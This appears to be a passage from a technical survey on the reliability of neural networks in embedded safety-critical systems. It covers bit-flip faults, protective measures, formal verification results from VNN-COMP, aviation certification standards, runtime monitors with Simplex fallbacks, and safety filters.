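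A network uses 32-bit biases because it sums many products of 8-bit numbers, and the total needs more than eight bits. The device adds the bias directly to that total, so both use the same step. If the weights and inputs each have a step of 0.01, the bias has a step of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Flipping bit 30 of the bias, the highest below the sign bit, changes it by 0.0001 × 2^30, or about 107,000. Flipping a bit in an 8-bit weight with a step of 0.01 changes the weight by at most 1.28. The bias also affects every output of its filter across the whole image.

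The 8-bit weights hold 90.3–99.8% of the parameter bits in these networks, so most random flips hit weights, where they do little harm. Random tests can therefore make a quantized network look safer than it is. Suppose 1% of the bits belong to biases, and a flip in a bias does 1,000 times as much damage as one in a weight. Bias flips would then cause about 91% of the expected damage, but a test with 50 random flips would miss the biases 61% of the time.

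An attacker can choose which bits to flip. In an earlier study that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite, flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million weight bits made an 8-bit ResNet-18 useless. That attack required knowing the weights, but Abumandour and colleagues reduced accuracy to the level of guessing without knowing any weight values. Their attack could use any flip within the high-precision parameters. When they could place the flips freely, it succeeded in at least 81.5% of runs on each of ten networks, four of them large language models. Successful runs typically needed at most 24 flips.

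For small networks, Zhang and colleagues could often prove that no single bit flip changes the result for a given set of inputs. Such a proof has to include the biases, which many earlier studies of attacks left out.

### Do neural networks tolerate faults gracefully?

*On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) argues that a neural network can tolerate the loss of units only if it has spare ones. Engineers had long assumed that a network would lose accuracy gradually as its parts failed, much as a brain can survive the loss of some cells. But if a network works just as well after losing ten units, its designers could have left those ten out. In practice, most networks do have spare units, because nobody knows the smallest number that would be enough.

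Testing this tolerance directly is impractical. A chip with 150 units that might lose any 50 of them has about 2 × 10^40 possible combinations of failures, each of which would need tests on many inputs. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the error from the network's structure. For a single failed unit in the first of two hidden layers, it is

error ≤ C × K × w₃ × N₂ × w₂,

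where C is the largest output the failed unit could have had, K is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, N₂ is the number of units in the second hidden layer, and w₂ and w₃ are the largest weights leading into and out of that layer. With C = 1, K = 1, 50 units and largest weights of 0.1, the error is at most 0.5. If the largest weights are 0.2, the limit rises to 2. Each further layer of 50 units with weights up to 0.1 multiplies the limit by five. Small, evenly spread weights therefore make a network more tolerant, and great depth can make it less so.

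The formula assumes that a failed unit outputs zero, so the network loses at most what that unit contributed. A bit flip that turns a weight of 0.5 into 10^38 adds a value much larger than any the network produced in training, and no realistic number of spare units can compensate for it.

The driving network supports both parts of this argument. The original version withstood most bit flips because many of its parameters did almost nothing. Pruning removed 99% of them with hardly any loss of accuracy, but without that spare capacity, the network was more sensitive to each fault.

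Small parameter changes could make even the original network fail. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues tried to protect it from bit flips by moving parameters slightly away from values at which a flip would fill the exponent with ones. When they changed 5,993 parameters by less than 1%, the overlap score stayed at 94.7%. When they allowed changes of up to 5%, they altered 21,544 parameters, or 0.07% of the total, and the score fell to 8.76%. It is therefore reasonable to expect oversized networks to fail gracefully when faults are limited, but unsafe to assume this as a general rule.

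### What protection costs and what it misses

A device can run the whole network two or three times and compare the results, but few embedded systems have that much time or energy to spare. The methods in the table that need less time and energy each deal with only some of the faults.

| Method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range limits | Extra comparisons, and extra memory traffic for the limits | Wrong values within the limits |
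| Error-correcting memory | Extra bits or extra decoding time | Several flips in one word, and faults in the calculation |
| Selective duplication | Double or triple work for the chosen part | Faults in everything else |
| Fault-aware training | More training, and access to the training data | Faults unlike those in training |

Range limits work like an activation function with an upper limit, but engineers can add them to a finished network. They record the smallest and largest values each layer produces in testing, and the device clips anything outside that range. Clipping works well against the huge values that bit flips in floating-point numbers produce, but it did nothing against the bias attack of Abumandour and colleagues, because 8-bit arithmetic already clips values to almost the same range. An unusual but genuine input may also produce a value outside the recorded range, and clipping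 it then introduces an error.

Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data. A common code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, corrects one flipped bit and detects two. This requires 12.5% more memory and circuits to do the checking. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues describe an alternative, MATE, which replaces the least important bits of each floating-point weight with check bits. It needs no extra memory, but decoding takes time. In quantized networks, the upper half of a 32-bit bias usually repeats the sign bit, so designers could use some of those bits for checking.

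Selective duplication repeats only the computations where a fault would matter most. *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* (Doran and Veljanovska, 2024) proposes this for a network that recognizes traffic signs. The device runs each operation in part of the first layer redundantly, compares the results and repeats the operation if they differ. A separate, simple program then uses these results to check whether the sign is octagonal. The device accepts "stop" only if the network and the shape check agree, but it accepts a less important sign, such as a parking ban, without the check.

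This protects against a false stop sign, but not against a fault elsewhere that makes the network miss a real one. Doran and Veljanovska also cite an earlier study, which concluded that partial duplication cannot guarantee reliable execution. Repeating a calculation also fails to detect a wrong stored weight, because the device uses the same weight both times and gets the same wrong answer. To detect this error, the device needs separate copies of the weights.

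Copying only the biases takes much less memory than copying the whole network. In the six networks above, everything except the 8-bit weights takes up 0.2–9.7% of the parameter memory, so two extra copies of that part would add between 0.4% and about 19%, compared with 200% for two extra copies of the whole network. The device can then take a majority vote among the three copies.

Fault-aware training exposes the network to simulated faults so that it learns not to rely too heavily on any one parameter. This doesn't slow the finished network. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite radiation tests in which quantized networks trained this way tolerated faults better than ordinary ones. But the training doesn't provide a way to detect faults or repair damaged weights once the network is running.

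Some protective measures add no work for the device. Engineers can merge each batch normalization step into the layer before it, which removes the most sensitive parameters and leaves the output unchanged when there is no fault. In the driving network, this made most layers less vulnerable to bit flips, but it also made some biases larger, and flips in those biases then caused more errors than before.

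### Noisy analog hardware

Analog accelerators carry out a network's multiplications and additions with physical quantities such as electric charge or light, rather than exact bits. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025), this can take orders of magnitude less energy than digital arithmetic. But every calculation is slightly wrong, and the errors vary between devices and change with temperature. The order in which the hardware adds numbers can also affect the result.

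Analog noise is usually small but affects every inference, unlike memory faults, which are rare but can be huge. Designers can prepare for analog noise by adding random noise to the network's calculations during training. Klein compared several ways of making networks tolerate noise and found that this method worked best, but only if the noise in training matched the noise in use. A network trained for a chip at room temperature may therefore do worse once the device warms up. Training on the chip itself captures its particular errors, but this is slow, requires access to the hardware and does not prevent later drift. Klein's variance-aware training instead adjusts the strength of the added noise to account for changing conditions, which kept performance more stable.

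## What can be proved about a network before the device ships?

Tests can miss rare failures, such as a near collision that needs an exact combination of speeds, or a bit flip in one of a few sensitive biases. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For networks the size of a typical embedded controller, software can now often find such a proof in seconds. However, the proof covers only the property, inputs and arithmetic that engineers specify, and the real device may differ from that specification.

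### Stating the problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of permitted inputs and a condition on the output. The claim to prove is

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies the condition.

For a motor controller, X might contain every speed from 0 to 3,000 revolutions a minute and every temperature from −20 to 80 °C, and the condition might be that the commanded current stays below 10 amperes. A verifier is a program that looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, engineers can confirm the failure by running the network once on that input. If it shows that none exists, the condition holds for every input in X.

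X usually contains too many inputs to try one by one, so the verifier has to use the network's structure. Each ReLU has two cases: active, where it passes its input on unchanged, and inactive, where it outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes the case for every ReLU, the network becomes a weighted sum, and standard linear programming can answer the question quickly. But n ReLUs have 2^n combinations of cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verification is still practical because most combinations never occur. If X is small, many ReLUs stay in one case throughout, and the verifier has to try both cases for only some of the others.

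### Interval bounds and splitting

The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit can have, one layer at a time. Consider a network with one input between −1 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds put y between 0 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because y is the absolute value of x. The interval bounds are too wide because they are computed for each term separately, and the two terms can never both be 1 for the same x.

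Splitting the input range at zero solves this. For x between −1 and 0, the first term is zero and the second lies between 0 and 1. For x between 0 and 1, the second term is zero and the first lies between 0 and 1. In both halves, y lies between 0 and 1, which is the true range.

### Linear relaxations and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation keeps some of the link to the input. If a ReLU's input z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, its output never rises above the line

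u(z − l)/(u − l),

and never falls below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, the upper lines for the two terms are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They add up to exactly 1, so the verifier can prove that y never exceeds 1 without splitting anything.

Relaxation is not always enough. The network

t = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose engineers want to prove that t never exceeds 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. With a slope of α = 0 for the second ReLU, the upper bound on t is 1. With α = 0.25, the best choice, it is 0.75. The property is true, but this relaxation cannot prove it.

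Branch-and-bound combines relaxation with splitting, and here a single split at x = 0 completes the proof. Below 0, both ReLUs are inactive and t is zero. Above 0, the first ReLU is always active, and a slope of 0.5 for the second gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Upper bound on t |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 1 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | 0.75 |
| Linear relaxation after a split at zero | 1 | 0.5 |
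| True maximum | 1 | 0.5 |

For a larger network, the verifier divides the problem into pieces and keeps a list of the unfinished ones. It bounds the output on each piece, discards the pieces where the property holds, searches the rest for counterexamples and splits what remains. It can split a piece by dividing an input's range or by treating a ReLU's two cases separately. Halving the range of each of a controller's five inputs makes only 32 pieces, but doing the same for an image with thousands of pixel values would make too many pieces to check, so verifiers for large image networks usually split ReLUs.

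### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. They fail to prove that t stays below 0.6, but that does not mean a counterexample exists. Branch-and-bound can be both sound and complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

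An adversarial attack can find counterexamples but cannot prove that there are none. SobolBox, one of the tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds satisfy that property. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, because the search may miss the true extremes.

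### Reluplex

Before Reluplex, specialized verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, which solves linear constraints by repeatedly correcting variables that fall outside their bounds. They gave each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and allowed the pair to violate the ReLU relation temporarily. The program corrects these violations, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it five times.

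They tested ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each about a single advisory. The table shows five of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 109.6 hours for the 41 |
| Intruder directly ahead (one of two such rules): never clear of conflict | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
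| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Time ran out |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 hours |

The counterexample confirmed a difference between the network and the lookup table that simulations had already shown. For the first property, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

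The running time depended heavily on the size of the input set. In another test, Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to one state could alter the network's advisory. The proof took 6 seconds when each scaled input could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when each could change by up to 0.1, probably because more ReLUs could switch between their two cases.

### The 2026 competition

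Verifiers are now much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* compares 13 tools on cloud computers, most of them with graphics processors. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT, proved the first property in the table above in less than three seconds for each of the 45 networks. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each of the 41 it could prove. Faster hardware accounts for some of the difference.

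*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition's main track had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks, up from 16 benchmarks the year before. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with linear relaxation, whose slopes it adjusts automatically. It solved 3,164 problems (93.8%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then a relaxation without splitting, solved 1,551.

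| Network | Parameters | Problems | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 80 | 27 s | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 348 s | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs, mostly one-bit weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 480 s | 80% |
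| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems alter only a single pixel, so most of the network's ReLUs cannot switch between active and inactive. Vision transformers use operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the people who proposed these problems had removed the easiest ones. The overall share of 93.8% therefore depends on which problems were chosen and does not estimate the share of properties engineers could settle in practice.

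Hard verification problems also limit what designers can claim about robust classifiers. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the result. Two networks in the competition had been trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 per colour value in small photographs. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the smaller network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the images undecided, and the wider one had 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. If every undecided image were robust, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy, at 74.61% compared with 72.62%, so these results do not show which network is more robust.

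### When verifiers disagree

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer attributes largely to a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum 58. The winner gave one, on a set of problems that includes deliberately hidden counterexamples.

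The organizers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, they reject the proof. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 vision transformer properties, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's creators had already removed most of the images for which an attack could find one. ACT may have been better at these problems, or some of its proofs may be wrong.

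Engineers can reduce this risk by running two independently written verifiers. The organizers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Checking a proof can be much simpler than finding it, so the checker would have fewer places for bugs.

### Choosing the right property

A proof is of little use if the property being proved is wrong. Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks broke the rule that "clear of conflict" must not get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. They later judged this behaviour acceptable because the system is meant to favour repeating its previous advisory, so the fault was in the rule. A network could satisfy all ten rules and still allow a collision, because none of them covers a series of advisories.

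For controllers, engineers can sometimes write a property of a single step that guarantees safety over any number of steps. They mark some states as safe, then prove that every marked state respects the machine's limits and that the controller's command always leads from one marked state to another. A machine that starts in a marked state can therefore never leave the marked region. The competition included 12 problems of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables. Six of the properties held and six did not, and three tools solved all 12.

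These proofs need a model of how the machine moves. In the quadrotor problems, the model was itself a small neural network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations. The winner solved all 80 problems, but the results apply to this model. To extend them to a real quadrotor, engineers would also have to bound the differences between the model and the equations, and between the equations and the real quadrotor.

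No exact rule defines the right answer for a perception network, so engineers usually prove a narrower property, that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a particular photograph. The proof does not cover photographs they did not check. Even this property often fails. In a set of 45 traffic sign problems, the verification tool α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and no tool proved any of the other nine. Yet two of the three networks had classified over 95% of the German test signs correctly.

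For some tasks, engineers can state useful rules without knowing the exact answer. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, contributed networks that estimate how long a part will last. Some rules require the estimate to change in the right direction when sensor readings shift, and others require it to stay within a given range under certain conditions. The winner settled all 62 of these problems.

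### Inputs outside the proof

Designers can often prove properties of a controller with few inputs across its whole operating range, but when the inputs are images, proofs can cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* concerns a camera that recognizes objects indoors. The tools solved up to 99 of its 100 problems, but the problems allowed only camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than a real robot's movement between two frames.

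A limit on how much each pixel can change also excludes common conditions, such as a shadow that darkens half the image. Some benchmarks use a second neural network to generate more realistic images. In one benchmark, four numbers describe an aircraft's position on a taxiway, its heading and its surroundings. The generator turns these into an image, and the controller turns the image into a steering command. The verifier treats the two networks as a single network with four inputs, so it can check the controller's behaviour over a range of positions instead of under small changes to single photographs.

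Several tools solved all 60 of these problems, but the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. They do not cover wet tarmac or a low sun, for example, if the generator never learned to produce those conditions. Engineers therefore still have to compare the generated images with real ones, which a verifier cannot do.

### Rounding errors in the proof and on the device

Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier and a device can therefore get different outputs from the same weights and inputs if they add the products in a different order.

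The verifier's own calculations also contain rounding errors. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error was too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but its proof applies to the device only if the model includes the device's arithmetic.

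Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the limits. The 2026 competition required every counterexample to respect the input limits exactly. If the network's output missed the range required for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received points, but the result could not overturn another tool's proof.

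Engineers can allow for small rounding errors by proving a stricter property. If the current must stay below 10 amperes and rounding can change it by at most 0.01, they can prove that it stays below 9.99 amperes when the network is computed without rounding. This works only if they have calculated a reliable bound on the rounding error.

### Quantized networks and flipped bits

Quantization causes much larger rounding errors, so a proof for the unquantized network may no longer hold, as Giacobbe and colleagues found. Verifiers can deal with this in two ways.

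The first way to account for rounding is to add the largest possible rounding error to the bounds. Suppose the device rounds each ReLU output in the example network t to the nearest 0.1. Each output can be wrong by up to 0.05, and t subtracts the second output twice, so the total error in t is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.15. The upper bound on t rises from 0.5 to 0.65, and the verifier can no longer prove that t stays below 0.6.

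The second way is to reproduce the device's integer arithmetic exactly. In this example, the rounding errors partly cancel and t never exceeds 0.5, so the property still holds. Exact checking is slower because rounding turns smooth slopes into many small steps, which straight lines bound poorly.

If the inputs have few bits, engineers can test every possible combination. Four 8-bit inputs have 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. A computer that evaluates a million a second would finish in 72 minutes, and the result would be a complete proof for that integer program. A fifth input would extend the run to almost 13 days, and an image would have too many combinations to test.

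To prove that a network tolerates a bit flip, a verifier has to consider changed weights as well as changed inputs. Flipping one bit of an 8-bit weight of 85 gives one of eight values between −43 and 117. The verifier can replace the weight with this interval and bound the output once, instead of checking eight networks. If the bound is too wide, it can divide the interval or check the eight values separately.

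A network with 10,000 such weights has 80,000 possible single flips but about 3.2 billion possible pairs. A proof for single flips does not cover pairs of flips or an attack that flips 24 chosen bits. For flips in the sensitive 32-bit biases, the property may not hold, and designers then have to protect the biases by other means.

### What certification bodies ask for

Manufacturers of conventional aviation software rely mainly on reviews and tests. The main standard, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), requires them to trace requirements to the code, test each requirement and, for critical software, measure how much of the code the tests execute. A supplement, DO-333, lets them use formal proofs in place of some tests. Tracing requirements and measuring code coverage suit neural networks poorly. A network's code consists of a few loops, and a handful of inputs may execute every line. Its behaviour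 depends mostly on thousands of weights, none of which an engineer chose to meet a particular requirement.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for public comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from SAE International (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft due by 31 December 2026, so it appears to be unfinished.

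The same page's description of AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" is misleading for most networks in embedded systems. Training usually involves chance, but once the weights are frozen, the same input gives the same output as long as the device performs the same arithmetic. Proofs about the finished network would be much harder without this consistency.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, presenting them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the proposed rules cover AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation and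 plans for a second proposal in 2026. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before the full agreement that an international standard needs.

Aviation has no settled rule on when tests can replace a proof for a neural network, because ED-324 is still a draft and EASA's rules are still proposals. For perception, manufacturers largely have to rely on tests, because they cannot write down the full property to prove. But tests alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of a large airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 500,000 years on a single aircraft.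 Simulations can run faster than real time and on many computers at once, but their results are only as reliable as the simulator.

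## Which checks and calculations must stay at run time?

A runtime monitor checks the current input, state or command while the device is running and can trigger a fallback. Unlike tests and proofs, it doesn't have to cover future inputs, so it can help even with a neural network that processes camera images, for which nobody can write down the full property to prove. In every cycle, the monitor uses part of the time that precomputation saved.

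### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

The simplest monitor compares each input with that input's lowest and highest values in the training data. Five inputs need ten comparisons, which take about a microsecond on a 100 MHz processor even at ten cycles each. For the small network that reproduces y = x² between 0 and 1, this check would catch every input outside the interval, where the errors are large. But it misses unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values. For example, a drone's motors can be off or its altitude can be rising in normal flight, but if both readings occur together for several seconds, a sensor has probably failed.

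Detectors of unfamiliar inputs look for such combinations by comparing a summary of the input, or of the network's internal values, with the same summary for the training data. For example, the autoencoder in the CMS trigger can detect unfamiliar events because it reconstructs them badly.

Designers can also train several networks for the same task and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose a device runs two versions of the x² network, one with four units and one with 100. Their outputs differ by 0.015 at x = 0.9 and by 0.24 at x = 2. The larger difference is a clear warning, but it understates the error because comparing the networks cannot detect a mistake they share. At x = 2, the networks give 2.75 and 2.99 while the correct value is 4, so the difference between them is less than a quarter of either error.

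*A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* (Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, 2020) proposes using networks with different designs or training data and combining their outputs by vote. Three networks of the same size take three times as much computation as one. Running one network twice, as some devices do to catch hardware faults, gives no estimate of uncertainty because both runs normally return the same answer.

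### Detection rates on embedded hardware

In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) built a monitor for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The monitor checks eight numbers for each image, including the average brightness, the largest value in one of the layers and the network's confidence. They calculated a normal range for each number in each class from 50,000 training images. The monitor flags an image if any number falls outside its range for the class the network chose.

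| Condition | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|
| Normal images, undamaged network | 1.03% |
| Bit flips that hardly changed accuracy | 1.0–1.1% |
| Bit flips that ruined accuracy | 66.5–100%, average 88.1% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 76.2% |
| Severe fog | 15.3% |
| Photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the classes | 13.6% |
| Successful ten-step adversarial attacks | 16.1% |
| Successful one-step adversarial attacks | 1.3% |

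The monitor was good at detecting harmful damage to the 32-bit weights, which tends to produce huge internal values. It missed most unfamiliar images and flagged one-step attacks hardly more often than normal images. Collecting more measurements did not solve this. When Sateesan and Dushku gave a different detector 232 numbers instead of eight, it flagged 5.4% of the images of house numbers, up from only 4.9%.

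The final decision takes two clock cycles on an FPGA, or about 15 nanoseconds at its top speed. This doesn't include calculating the eight numbers, which the prototype did on an ordinary processor.

A false-alarm rate of 1.03% sounds low, but a controller that runs 1,000 times a second would get about ten false alarms a second. Sateesan and Dushku therefore raise the alarm only if at least two of the last three images are flagged. If each image is flagged independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm in any three images is

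3p²(1 − p) + p³.

This is 0.03% for normal images and 5% for the house numbers, so a lasting change of that kind would trigger an alarm within 300 images more than 99% of the time. A single unfamiliar image would never trigger one. Consecutive images from a real camera resemble each other, so flags tend to come in clusters and false alarms may be more common than calculated.

*AdvScan* (2026) detects adversarial inputs from the power that a microcontroller draws. It reports 99.984% accuracy and a detection latency of 2.6 milliseconds on two microcontrollers. That latency would fit within the kite's 150-millisecond cycle, but not the impact wrench's 1-millisecond cycle. The monitor can also run alongside the network without delaying it, but the device may then act on a few bad outputs before the monitor raises an alarm.

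### Switching to a trusted controller

An alarm is useful only if the device can switch to a better action. A common arrangement for this is *Simplex*, which combines a high-performance controller, a simpler trusted controller and a decision module that switches between them (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two controllers need not do the same job. For instance, a network might steer a rover through a corridor, while its fallback can only brake.

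The decision module has to switch while the trusted controller can still recover, so engineers estimate the set of recoverable states at design time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, did this for a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and two speeds. They calculated a matrix P such that the trusted controller should be able to recover from any state with

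xᵀPx < 1.

The left side is zero when the pendulum is balanced and grows as the pendulum moves away from that position. When it reaches 1, the trusted controller takes over. The network gets control back only when the value falls below 0.1, which prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly at the boundary. In one test, the network failed to keep the pendulum balanced after a push, and the trusted controller steadied it before the network resumed control.

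Calculating xᵀPx took at most 0.38 microseconds. The network's command took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, including communication, so the slowest command left only 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond control period. The monitor also switches if no new command arrives in time, so a late command does not leave the pendulum without a controller.

A bad command can push the machine beyond recovery before the next check, so the monitor should predict the next state and test that prediction. Nesti and colleagues left out this step to save time, and the omission caused no failure in their experiments.

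In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) found that predicting only one step ahead may not be enough. Their wheeled delivery robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path and issues a command every 50 milliseconds. In a simulation that used the same equations as the monitor, they made the main controller steer the wrong way. Predicting one step ahead kept the robot within 1 metre of its path in every run. The table shows the real robot's results, combined across two trusted controllers and three path curvatures.

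| Prediction | Times the trusted controller took over | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 36 | 19 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 42 | 27 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 86 | 0 | 0.94 m |
| 0.75 s | 46 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof held for the equations, but the real robot did not follow them closely enough. The team found the half-second prediction by trial in a more realistic simulator, so it is not proven safe, and the largest deviation was only 6 centimetres inside the limit. When the monitor could also switch between the two trusted controllers during a recovery, the same prediction led to three violations in 43 recoveries, with deviations of up to 1.11 metres.

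### Correcting the command

A safety filter leaves the network in control but replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. For a network command u_net, it solves

minimize over u: ‖u − u_net‖², such that u is safe in the current state.

Suppose a drone's speed towards a wall, in metres a second, may not exceed its distance from the wall in metres. At 2 metres, the limit is 2 metres a second, so the filter reduces a command of 3 metres a second to 2 and leaves a command of 1 unchanged. At half a metre, the limit is half a metre a second. This kind of rule is called a control barrier function. It limits how quickly the machine may use up its remaining safety margin, so the filter begins to act before the machine reaches the boundary.

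The filter solves an optimization problem in every cycle, which is the kind of work the network was supposed to remove. But it chooses only the current command, while MPC plans a whole sequence. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, ran a filter on an electric motor drive in at most 28.04 microseconds, or 19% of the 150-microsecond sampling period. Their filter guarantees that the motor stays within its limits as long as disturbances stay below a known size. They also offer a faster, learned approximation, but the guarantee applies only to the exact filter.

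Jäger and colleagues note that if a command affects a machine's motion in a sufficiently nonlinear way, the filter's problem loses the simple form that solvers handle quickly, and its worst-case running time becomes difficult to bound. A filter can also switch on and off rapidly near the boundary, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

### A timing budget

Suppose a controller has a 1-millisecond cycle. Its network takes 0.05 milliseconds, a check takes 0.1 and calculating a fallback command takes 0.3. The fallback runs only after an alarm, which happens in 1% of cycles.

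| Cycle | Time used | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 ms | 0.85 ms |
| Alarm | 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.45 ms | 0.55 ms |
| Average | 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.153 ms | 0.847 ms |

If the designers reserve only the average, they might give 0.8 milliseconds to other tasks, such as reading sensors and sending data. An ordinary cycle then takes 0.95 milliseconds and meets its deadline. A cycle with an alarm takes 1.25 milliseconds, so the fallback command arrives late when the device needs it. Alarms also tend to come in runs, for example while a sensor is faulty, so the device may miss many deadlines in a row. The designers therefore have to reserve 0.45 milliseconds in every cycle, which leaves at most 0.55 for everything else.

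If the fallback runs last, it has to start by 0.7 milliseconds into the cycle, and the check has to start by 0.6. If the network hasn't finished by then, a timer should end the wait and start the fallback.

If the network replaced a solver that took 0.8 milliseconds, it saves 0.75 milliseconds on its own, but only 0.35 milliseconds with the check and the reserved fallback. A solver with a worst-case time below 0.45 milliseconds would need less reserved time than the network with its check and fallback.

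Each of these times also has to be a worst-case execution time. The robot's decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 at worst, almost 150 times as long, which was acceptable in a 50-millisecond cycle. If the 0.1-millisecond check varied as much, it could take nearly 15 milliseconds, and the schedule would fail.

### Letting a network help the solver

Designers can also keep the solver and use a network to speed it up. In a warm start, the network provides an initial guess, which the solver improves until it meets the usual tolerance. A poor guess makes the solver take longer, but the answer must still meet the same tolerance. *π-MPPI* (2025) uses a network this way to control fixed-wing aircraft. Its solver is guaranteed to converge to the best answer from any starting point, so the network affects only how quickly the solver converges.

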